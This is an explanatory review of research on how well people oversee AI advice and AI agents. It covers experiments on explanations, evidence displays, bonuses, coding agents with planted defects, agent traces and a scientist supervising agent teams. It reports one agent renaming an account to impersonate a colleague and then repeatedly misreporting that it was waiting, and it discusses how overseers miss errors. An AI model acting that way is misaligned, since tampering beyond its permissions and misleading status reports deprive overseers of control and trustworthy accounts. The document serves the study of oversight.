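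Computer code is harder to check than a proof but easier than a police report. Tests can show in seconds whether a program gives the expected results. But Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code written by general-purpose models frequently passed its tests and was still unfit for use, because the tests didn't cover every requirement. To judge whether code is easy to maintain or solves the right problem, a reviewer has to read much of it.

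The argument is strongest for open-ended writing. Relins and Birks point out that a written analysis can mislead without containing a false statement, by leaving out relevant evidence or giving it the wrong emphasis. There may also be no agreed standard for what a good analysis contains.

Some errors take much less time to check for than others. Suppose a model summarises a 200-page case file in 20 statements, each with a page reference, and an officer needs two minutes to read a page or to compare a statement with the page it cites. Reading the whole file would take 400 minutes, but checking the summary would take only 40. The officer could catch every false statement by checking the summary, but if it leaves out a threat recorded on page 143, only someone who reads that page will find it.

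Repeating the work can also be worthwhile. When two radiologists read the same mammogram, the hospital pays for both readings because each radiologist may see something the other misses. Relins and Birks's argument counts against an organisation that promises to save most of the labour and still keep the protection, but not against using a model as a second opinion after a person has done the full analysis.

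Reviewers who redo the work themselves can still fail to correct the AI's errors. The heart-sound participants who judged each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation did all that the argument requires of a reviewer, yet they left about half of the errors in the last block uncorrected. Working independently gives reviewers a reason to object, but they must also trust their own judgment when the AI disagrees.

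The argument does imply a definite limit for a reviewer who has too little time to repeat the work, but the limit differs from task to task. Suppose 60 of every 100 errors in the model's summaries are false statements and 40 are omissions. An officer who only compares statements with their cited pages cannot reliably correct more than 60% of the errors, however careful or experienced the officer is. To do better, the officer would have to read some of the pages the summary does not cite.

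## What raises an overseer's chance of correcting an error?

The correction probability, c, rises when an overseer becomes more suspicious of every output (a lower threshold) or gets better at telling wrong outputs from right ones (higher sensitivity). But becoming more suspicious also raises the false override rate, f.

Suppose an overseer with a sensitivity of 1 reviews 1,000 yes-or-no answers, 100 of them wrong, and corrects 40 errors while spoiling about 95 right answers. If a warning makes the overseer suspicious enough to correct 60 errors, the number of spoiled answers rises to about 205. If better evidence raises sensitivity to about 1.5 instead, the overseer corrects the same 60 errors and still spoils only about 95 right answers. (All these values are assumed or calculated.)

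*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection to model how people take AI advice. In its model, people who are less accurate than the AI do better if they accept more of its advice. A remedy that makes people more accepting can therefore improve overall accuracy even though they correct fewer errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes research that reports only accuracy and agreement with the AI, because those figures can't show whether a design has changed people's threshold.

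### AI help that reduced corrections

Some researchers hope more AI help will make reviewers better at finding errors, for example by showing them alternative answers or breaking a hard question into parts. Shi and colleagues tested both kinds of help in their October 2026 study of AI safety questions. Sonnet provided candidate answers, and Gemini divided the questions into parts and partly answered them. The table shows the accuracy of committees of three online raters with and without this help, based on 35,613 individual judgements.

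| Questions | Candidate answers: unaided → aided | Divided questions: unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Those the helping model got wrong alone | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Those the helping model got right alone | about 76% → 84% | about 78% → 89% |

Committees with candidate answers gave about 220 fewer right answers than unaided committees on the questions Sonnet had got wrong and about 190 more on those it had got right, so overall accuracy barely changed. Majority voting doesn't explain the loss on Sonnet's errors, because individual raters also did worse on questions the models got wrong. Averaged across the eight datasets, their accuracy on these questions was 12.6 percentage points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with divided questions.

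In one dataset, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with divided questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. This looks like a change in threshold, with raters readier to approve any plan. The effects varied widely by topic. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on questions about bias and fairness by more than 30 points, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions that needed a web search, which the assistant could not do.

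Shi and colleagues describe one conversation in which a chatbot assumed a user was male in an answer about eating disorders, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly judged the denial deceptive. The aided raters could see the correct answer among the candidates, but two of the three chose the wrong one. The researchers picked this case because the effect was unusually large, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

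The researchers also call their comparisons observational. Each condition had a separate recruitment round, and the records don't show that assignment was random. The unaided raters also judged independently, without seeing an AI answer. The study therefore doesn't show that the help was worse than ordinary review, in which an overseer sees a single AI answer and accepts or rejects it.

Seeing the model's answers may be part of what went wrong with the divided questions. In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had people answer the parts of a question without seeing the model's answers directly, and found less sign of overreliance. In the later study, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts in one dataset, so raters there mostly reviewed its answers. But according to Shi and colleagues, the earlier method failed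 completely at detecting deception, because the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

### Explanations and evidence

An explanation may help an overseer spot the AI's faulty reasoning, but only if the overseer checks it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than doing the task without the AI. An explanation that is hard to check may make the answer more persuasive.

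In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had bought or assessed used cars before, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. They received advice from an AI that judged 75% of the listings correctly. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts for the photographs and for the technical specifications, or both.

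Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, but they did not help people find errors. Participants overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could explain. They did better overall with explanations because they overruled right advice less often (25.4% of the time compared with 30.1%). The separate verdicts had a similar effect on right advice, but they also reduced corrections of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

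People who saw all this information made the right decision for 66.9% of listings, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict, because the AI was right 75% of the time.

The separate verdicts were unlikely to expose errors in this experiment because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether its two verdicts agreed or conflicted. Participants still treated agreement as a reason to accept the advice. Showing conflicts didn't change people's decisions here, but it might be more useful in a system that makes most of its errors when its sources disagree.

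Explanations have not reliably protected professionals either. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and explanations did not fully undo the harm. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared decisions about tutoring made by tutors and by people recruited online. When a wrong AI suggestion came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits 75.5%. The tutors no longer had a significant advantage when the suggestion came with written reasoning, but they did when the program also highlighted relevant passages.

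A more promising approach is to show reviewers the evidence an AI has gathered but withhold its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* by asking people recruited online to fact-check sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its output. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

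When the fact-checker's verdict on a sentence was right, people who saw only its search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Another group saw two opposing arguments about each sentence, which neither helped nor harmed them.

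The table compares the car and fact-checking experiments. Both had two possible final answers, so sensitivity can be calculated from the published rates.

| Information shown | Final answer wrong when the AI was right | Final answer right when the AI was wrong | Sensitivity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: overall verdict only | 32% | 44% | 0.3 |
| Cars: explanations and separate verdicts added | 23% | 35% | 0.4 |
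| Facts: no AI output | 29% | 62% | 0.9 |
| Facts: search results and quotations | 21% | 64% | 1.2 |

The extra information about cars mostly moved people's threshold, whereas the evidence about facts improved their sensitivity. The evidence did not measurably raise the share of the fact-checker's errors that people got right, but it helped them make better use of the AI's good work without being misled by its mistakes. This benefit may depend on the quality of the search, because a wrong verdict can rest on sound quotations. If the search had found only misleading pages, the evidence might have misled people too.

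### Confidence scores and warnings

Confidence scores could help reviewers decide which outputs to check most carefully, but low scores weren't enough to protect people from the fact-checker's errors in the DeepMind experiment. The scores were fairly accurate and were 62% or less for all 280 sentences. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw it with its score still did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw the verdict alone also did worse, but not significantly. This doesn't prove that the score caused the harm.

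The groups with AI help had also read several warnings that the information could be misleading. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, reports that a general warning about ChatGPT's mistakes did not change how people used its diagnostic advice. Other interventions, which focused on the source of the information, made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

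Specific information seems to work better than a general warning, which gives a reviewer no reason to doubt one output more than another. The same review cites research in three domains in which people became better at verifying errors, and relied on the AI more appropriately, after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. Such knowledge in effect raises sensitivity. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer who knows that a program often misreads handwritten doses can check those more carefully without becoming suspicious of everything else.

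### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Making people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's should help if they miss errors because the AI's answer anchors them. According to *AI Watchdog*, this kind of cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in tasks with a single decision. But three forms of it failed in a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. They worked especially poorly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the heart-sound trial, participants who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer did not correct more of its errors.

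Answering before seeing the AI's output can only help overseers keep right answers they would have reached alone. Suppose an overseer would have answered correctly alone in 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong, and answering first raises the share of those right answers they keep from 70% to 90%. Their chance of correcting an error then rises from 42% to 54%. If they would have answered correctly alone in only 20% of those cases, it rises from 14% to 18%. These invented figures leave out errors that the overseer recognises only from the AI's output. Answering first may also make people hold on to wrong answers more firmly, which would raise the false override rate.

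The other drawback is effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. People often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Requiring an independent answer also uses up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save, and a busy reviewer may start entering a careless first answer just to see the AI's.

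### Training and seeded errors

Training might help reviewers recognise the kinds of mistakes a system makes. A lesson about automation errors helped the student flight crews reject false instructions, but it did not help them notice unannounced events. The sepsis review recommends simulations in which clinicians face deliberately wrong AI recommendations, but does not report a trial of their effect.

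An employer could plant known errors, called seeded errors, among real outputs and later tell reviewers which ones they missed. This could improve their work because errors would be less rare, reviewers would have a stronger reason to check, and the feedback could teach them what to look for. No published trial seems to have tested this combination with experts who review AI advice. Dong and colleagues planted errors only to measure how many the experts caught, so their experiment could not show whether feedback would have helped.

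The closest evidence comes from Becker and colleagues' search experiments, in which planted targets raised people's sensitivity to real ones. Without that gain, planting errors would be much less attractive. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 10 real errors, and an employer adds 50 outputs with planted errors. The overseer has a sensitivity of 2 and treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If they change only their threshold, and set it optimally, they will catch about 8 of the 10 real errors instead of 4, but raise about 105 false alarms instead of 16. They will also have 50 more outputs to review.

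The seeded errors must also resemble real ones. If an employer plants only obvious arithmetic mistakes, reviewers may become excellent at finding those but no better at noticing that a report has left out an important fact, so their rising scores on seeded errors would overstate their progress.

### Payment and accountability

Reviewers may also accept wrong advice because correcting it isn't worth the effort. In Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a simple model describes a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the task alone. The person does best for themselves by accepting whenever:

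P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

The effort is the burden of solving the task, the reward is what the person gains from a right answer, and the penalty is what they lose from a wrong one. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone, the effort is 2, and the reward and penalty add up to 20. They should accept any AI answer with at least a 70% chance of being right, even though their own answers are right more often. A bonus for solving the task correctly can remove this incentive. The bonus has to equal the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, which is 2.5 here.

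Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses with 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. A control group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second group earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence for each right answer, but could earn a 6-pence bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence.

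The flat bonus slightly lowered accuracy, from 64.3% in the control group to 63.2%. People often chose to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer. This happened 45% of the time with the flat bonus and 17% in the control group. In some of these cases, people may have honestly agreed with the AI, but participants also admitted copying its answer for the money.

The targeted bonus led to better accuracy, at 65.3% overall. On images that people generally classify better than the AI, accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% in the control group. Accuracy was also higher on images that the AI generally classifies better, so there was no sign that people replaced more of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones there. But participants offered the bonus finished fewer images, about 23.6 on average compared with 25.4 in the control group.

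These gains in accuracy are less certain than the published tests suggest. Holstein and colleagues report the 7-point gain as highly significant, but its standardised size is only 0.25. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test of a difference that small gives a t value of about 1.4, which could easily arise by chance. There is much stronger evidence that bonuses changed how often people accepted the AI's answer. The bonus rewarded people for solving tasks alone, whether or not the AI was wrong, so the experiment did not test payment for catching errors.

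Accountability could provide a similar motive without a bonus, although it made no significant difference in Mosier and colleagues' trial with pilots. Its effect may depend on what overseers have to justify. If they had to justify a sample of their approvals as well as their overrides, they would have less reason to let doubtful outputs pass, though this would take more time.

### Which effects hold for experts, and for how long?

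The more encouraging results come mainly from people without specialist expertise. Jain and colleagues' evidence display and Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus both partly worked with people recruited online, and the crew training helped students. Experts might benefit more from raw evidence than non-specialists do because they know how to interpret it, or less because they already know much of what it contains.

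Remedies have had less favourable results in tests with professionals. Explanations did not fully protect clinicians from a biased model, and greater accountability did not significantly reduce pilots' errors. In the heart-sound trial, answering before seeing the AI's answer did not visibly benefit the physicians and medical students. Tutors resisted wrong suggestions better than people recruited online in most conditions, but this was because of who they were, not because of a remedy.

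Most of these experiments also lasted a single session. The typical participant finished the car experiment in 17 minutes and the bonus experiment in 12. A warning or a new display may attract attention at first and then become routine, and people may find new ways to game a bonus after months of working under it.

Jain and colleagues provide rare evidence from several rounds of the same task. Raters working without AI improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy across all sentences between the first and last rounds. By the last round, the search results and quotations no longer gave raters a significant benefit on sentences where the fact-checker was unsure. The full output, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence score, now made raters less accurate overall than working without AI.

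Practice probably explains the improvement, since the raters came from the same pool and had done more fact-checking by the last round. But the rounds were not a controlled test of practice, and weaker raters may have been less likely to return.

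## What changes when the overseer supervises an AI agent?

An AI agent carries out a task in a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages, and chooses each one based on what has happened so far. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. Instead of searching the staff directory, the agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

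Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside it. An overseer who read only the final report would have learned that the agent had no code, but not that it had tampered with an account. An overseer who watched the whole run would have had to pick out the two harmful actions from all the others. Stopping the agent at the end would have left the account with the wrong name.

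The overseer of an AI agent often can't see the agent's output next to the information it was based on, or approve the agent's actions before they take effect. A radiologist who reviews an AI's reading of a mammogram can do both, because the image and the answer are side by side and nothing happens to the patient until the radiologist signs.

### How an error spreads through a run

Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In a 100-step run, an error would roughly occur at step 18 and become visible at step 85, after the agents had built dozens of steps on it.

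In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A careful human reader could therefore have found many of these errors in time, but going back to an earlier point would often not have fixed them. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

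Claude, a language model, made all these judgements and rated its confidence as high for fewer than half of the runs. No human overseer took part. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often agents make errors or recover from them.

A long run also gives an overseer more chances to notice an error. In a hypothetical run, an error leaves one sign at each of five later steps, and the overseer has an independent 20% chance of noticing each sign. The overseer then has a 67% chance of noticing at least one. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because an overseer who has accepted the false assumption behind an error will tend to interpret each later sign using that assumption.

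With an agent, the correction probability, c, also depends on how quickly the overseer notices an error. Stopping the agent before it sends a wrong payment corrects the error, but stopping it afterward only prevents further payments. Speed did not affect c in the experiments where the AI's advice waited for a decision.

### Code that passes its tests

The clearest measurements of people overseeing an agent come from programming. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which only a specific check would reveal.

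Participants had full authority over the code. They could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the supplied tests before they handed it over, but they were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions. Most were not expert programmers: six rated their Python skills as beginner, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced.

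They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The table shows the results by task.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves members out of all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
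| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the file, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

These rates are rough because each task had so few attempts. The 95% confidence interval is about 0% to 38% for the class times and 43% to 95% for the charges. The intervals still don't overlap, although the tasks were similar in length and the agent was the same. The overall 39% would have been quite different with other defects.

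Participants' confidence hardly varied between tasks. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. An employer would have learned very little by asking them whether the code met the requirements.

Dissanayake and colleagues explain this gap by separating three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as inspecting the code, running tests or asking questions. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

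In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some behavioural checking beyond the required tests. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In the charges task, a sensible test with a cancelled charge would not have revealed the defect, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero.

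Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 of the 71 cases. In five of these they looked at the evidence but missed what it meant. In the other 30 they recognised the defect, and they fixed it in 26. They resolved two more defects in other ways. If those two count as noticed, they noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45%) and repaired 28 of them (88%). Participants were clearly worse at noticing defects than at repairing them, though repair would probably be harder in a large program than in a single short function.

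The researchers had planted the defects, so they knew which code was wrong without needing a model to judge it. They classified participants' messages and tests by hand. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of that portion.

Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but these groups were tiny. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others. This doesn't prove that spending more time would raise the catch rate, since fixing a defect also takes time.

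After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. Their resolution rate then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round, more of their checks addressed a risk in the task, though they did not check more often. One participant said the first results suggested the questions might contain a trap. Few users outside an experiment learn within an hour which of their approvals were wrong.

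Seeing the agent fail may also have made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If it holds up, people overseeing an agent that is usually right would keep becoming less careful again.

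### Reading the record afterwards

Many users prefer to give an agent a task, do something else while it works and check the result when it has finished. To make that possible, agents provide a trace, a record of their reasoning and actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with such traces. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

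In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. The other tasks went better. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to a shopping cart and in five of ten attempts to collect recipes.

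Participants found the ordinary trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries for the second study. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation version described the answer in a short text that linked to screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement met. Participants reviewed finished runs and could still open the full trace.

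| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a plan can be sensible even if the agent misread a page while carrying it out.

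The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that linked the specification to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with each interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use a browser to check anything.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
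| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The confidence intervals for the overall effects on accuracy, time and confidence all include no effect. Time fell most when people correctly rejected a wrong answer, from 271 to 230 seconds, but that difference could also be due to chance.

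The small gain in accuracy with the new interface came entirely from fewer false overrides. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, so the catch rate did not change. They also rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

It also made people more confident when they were wrong. This is the best-supported difference in the study, although it rests on 11 judgements with each interface. The green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers made them by hand from the agent's own account, and a requirement the agent falsely claimed to have met still got a tick. The participants had some experience with agents but were not specialists in the tasks' subjects. The researchers took the tasks from an existing benchmark with known answers, so this study did not depend on a model judge either.

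### One scientist and a team of agents

An expert who supervises agents for many hours has a far longer record to review. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which one scientist directed a team of agents at an American synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to four specialised agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and displayed the results.

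The sessions took more than 50 active hours and produced 4,794 messages, which contained about 6.6 million tokens (the pieces of words that language models process). The scientist wrote less than 1% of those tokens. Reading everything once would take about 330 hours, assuming that a token is about three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute.

Luthra and colleagues had AI models go through the messages to find out who had caught which errors. The models identified 335 errors by agents, and the scientist was the first to catch 53 of them (16%). The share was 19% in the first session, 9% in the second and 21% in the third. Agents caught the rest, including many of their own.

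The 16% covers only errors that somebody caught, so it is not a catch rate. Any errors that nobody noticed would make the scientist's share smaller, though the scientist might also have caught some of the errors that an agent caught first. The labels are also uncertain. A human annotator checked 21 of the reconstructed corrections and upheld 18, while two models from another developer upheld 84% and 79% of all 392, which include corrections of the scientist's own errors. Because they come from a single scientist, the figures are weak evidence of how well scientists in general supervise agents.

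The individual cases show how an expert can contribute without reading everything. In the third session, the scientist asked for measurements as close together as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. The messages indicated that everything was in order, but the scientist noticed in a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. An agent then found and corrected the fault in the program.

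The scientist rarely had to repair anything. Luthra and colleagues credit the scientist with one fix in three sessions, and agents made most of the other fixes. An agent has an advantage over a system that only gives advice, because the overseer can notice a problem, describe it and leave the repair to the agent. The agents also caught 19 of the 21 recorded errors that the scientist made, such as a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

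### Saying no is often not enough

Whether an agent corrects an error after an objection depends on what the objection contains. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* with clinical AI systems, some of which were agents. They replayed 300 patient cases in stages, without affecting any patient's care. At each stage, the system made decisions about tests, treatment and discharge using only the evidence available at that point.

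The researchers then went back to a system's first error and continued the case with different kinds of feedback. A bare rejection contained only a notice that the decision had not been accepted and an instruction to reconsider. A structured correction included the problem, the right action and the reason. The table shows the results for 150 such errors.

| Outcome | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
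|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Original error gone, and the new decision defensible and free of serious risk | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated safety problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The first row gives the chance of repair, the last step in a correction. If an overseer notices and objects to half of a system's errors (an assumed rate), bare rejections would correct about 12% of all errors and structured corrections about 37%. The heart-sound trial could not show this difference because its task had only two possible answers.

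The same correction written as ordinary prose worked about as well (72.6%), so the benefit came from its content. But the content also seems to have led to more new problems, with a difference of 10.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Chen and colleagues suspect that systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Only 39.6% of structured corrections led to a repaired error, a defensible decision and no new safety problem within two stages. An overseer who stops checking once the original error is gone would miss many of the later problems.

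These figures describe how systems respond to an objection. No human overseer had to notice the errors, because an AI judge picked them out, and the feedback followed a script. Three people with clinical backgrounds rated the outcome of each case, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. This human review was worthwhile, because the AI judge considered 50% of all decisions potentially unsafe and the clinicians only 23.5%. Clinicians also disagreed with each other. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors in a pilot study, their agreement on whether an error was potentially harmful was only slightly better than chance.

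The study also shows the risk of reviewing only the final result. The clinicians rated 55% of the hospital runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis as including an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. If an agent had carried out those decisions, a correct diagnosis at discharge would have come too late to prevent the harm.

### Permission requests and stop buttons

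Developers often have a person step in only at particular moments. The agent asks permission before certain actions, or the person watches it and stops it when something goes wrong.

A permission request protects only against errors that the overseer recognises from the request. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, some of whom described approving commands without examining them. One watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. In the X-ray sessions, the agent that ran the instrument asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly. Such minor requests can get an overseer used to approving. These self-reports and single observations don't establish how often users approve actions without reading them.

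A stop button is useful only if someone knows that something is wrong. According to Luthra and colleagues, the X-ray scientist could disconnect the agents from the instrument at any time by closing one program. But the scientist found the points on the wrong grid by looking at a plot, and being able to disconnect the agents did not help with that.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

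Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way AI agents are now designed weakens the people who are supposed to oversee them. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Passi works at Data & Society, a research institute. Their argument has four main steps.

1. Developers cannot test everything a flexible agent might do, so someone has to supervise it while it runs.
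2. That person must follow a long and rapid stream of plans, reasoning and actions while pursuing their own goal and answering permission requests. People cannot keep this up, and they develop "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve.
3. People who leave their work to an agent lose practice in the skills and critical thinking that supervision requires.
4. Developers use people's approval to evaluate and train agents. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, which makes good oversight harder still.

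Measurements support the second step best. People missed most silent defects in the coding study and nearly half of the wrong answers in the last trace study, even though the tasks were short and their job was to check. But neither study measured fatigue or varied the amount of material, so they don't show how quickly performance falls as the record grows. Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for how often users approve requests without reading them.

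The third step, the claim that oversight itself "degrades the overseer", goes further than the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills and reduced critical thinking among people who use AI or automation, including an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI is quite different from supervising an agent. The claim does fit Bainbridge's older argument about operators who lose practice. A direct test would measure how well people catch errors before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who did the same work without agents.

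The available short-term results don't show a decline. The programmers resolved more silent defects in the second round than in the first, and the X-ray scientist caught about the same share of errors in the third session as in the first. Neither result refutes the argument, because the programmers had just received feedback on their mistakes and three sessions are too few to show a loss of skill.

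The fourth step is the most speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". They cite evidence that users prefer models that flatter them, so approval can diverge from quality. They do not report a case in which an agent became harder to oversee after a developer trained it on tired overseers' approvals.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Its answer is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt. The second round of the coding study suggests that they can when someone shows them their mistakes, though most users may not get such feedback.

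Mitchell and colleagues agree that better traces and explanations are necessary, but they caution that these may not be enough, because people seldom read explanations closely and evaluating them takes the same critical thinking that AI use weakens. The last trace study supports this view. Its interface was designed to help people find errors, but it left the catch rate unchanged and made people more confident in their mistakes.

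Finally, a system can become more accurate even if its overseer gets worse at correcting errors. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% of tasks to 1%, while its overseer's correction probability falls from 50% to 20% (all invented values). The share of tasks that end with an error still drops from 5% to 0.8%. Most users would probably accept that exchange for routine work, but it is much less attractive if the remaining errors are the most damaging ones or can't be undone. Some people go further and expect agents to become so reliable that oversight no longer matters. Against this stronger claim, Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on human preferences depends on the judgement of the same weakened overseers.

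## How should oversight of agents be designed around a reviewer who misses errors?

Designers of agent oversight have to decide which outputs a person reviews and what happens to the errors that person misses. Four quantities are enough for a first estimate: the AI's accuracy before review (a), the share of outputs a person reviews (k), the correction probability (c) and the false override rate (f).

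If the reviewer checks a random share k of the outputs, the rest stay as the AI produced them and are right with probability a. A reviewed output is right with the same probability as under full review, a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c. Weighting the two groups by their size and simplifying gives:

Final accuracy = a + k[(1 − a)c − af]

Inside the brackets, the first term is what review gains by correcting errors and the second is what it loses by spoiling right outputs.

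Azevedo considers a case in which an AI is right 55% of the time and a reviewer corrects 65% of its errors and never overrides a correct output. Reviewing every output then gives an accuracy of 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.65, or about 84%. A target of 80% requires 25 of the 29.25 percentage points that full review adds, so the reviewer has to check about 85% of the outputs. The table shows some variations on this case, and all its values are assumed or calculated.

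| AI accuracy (a) | Correction probability (c) | False override rate (f) | Accuracy with full review | Coverage needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
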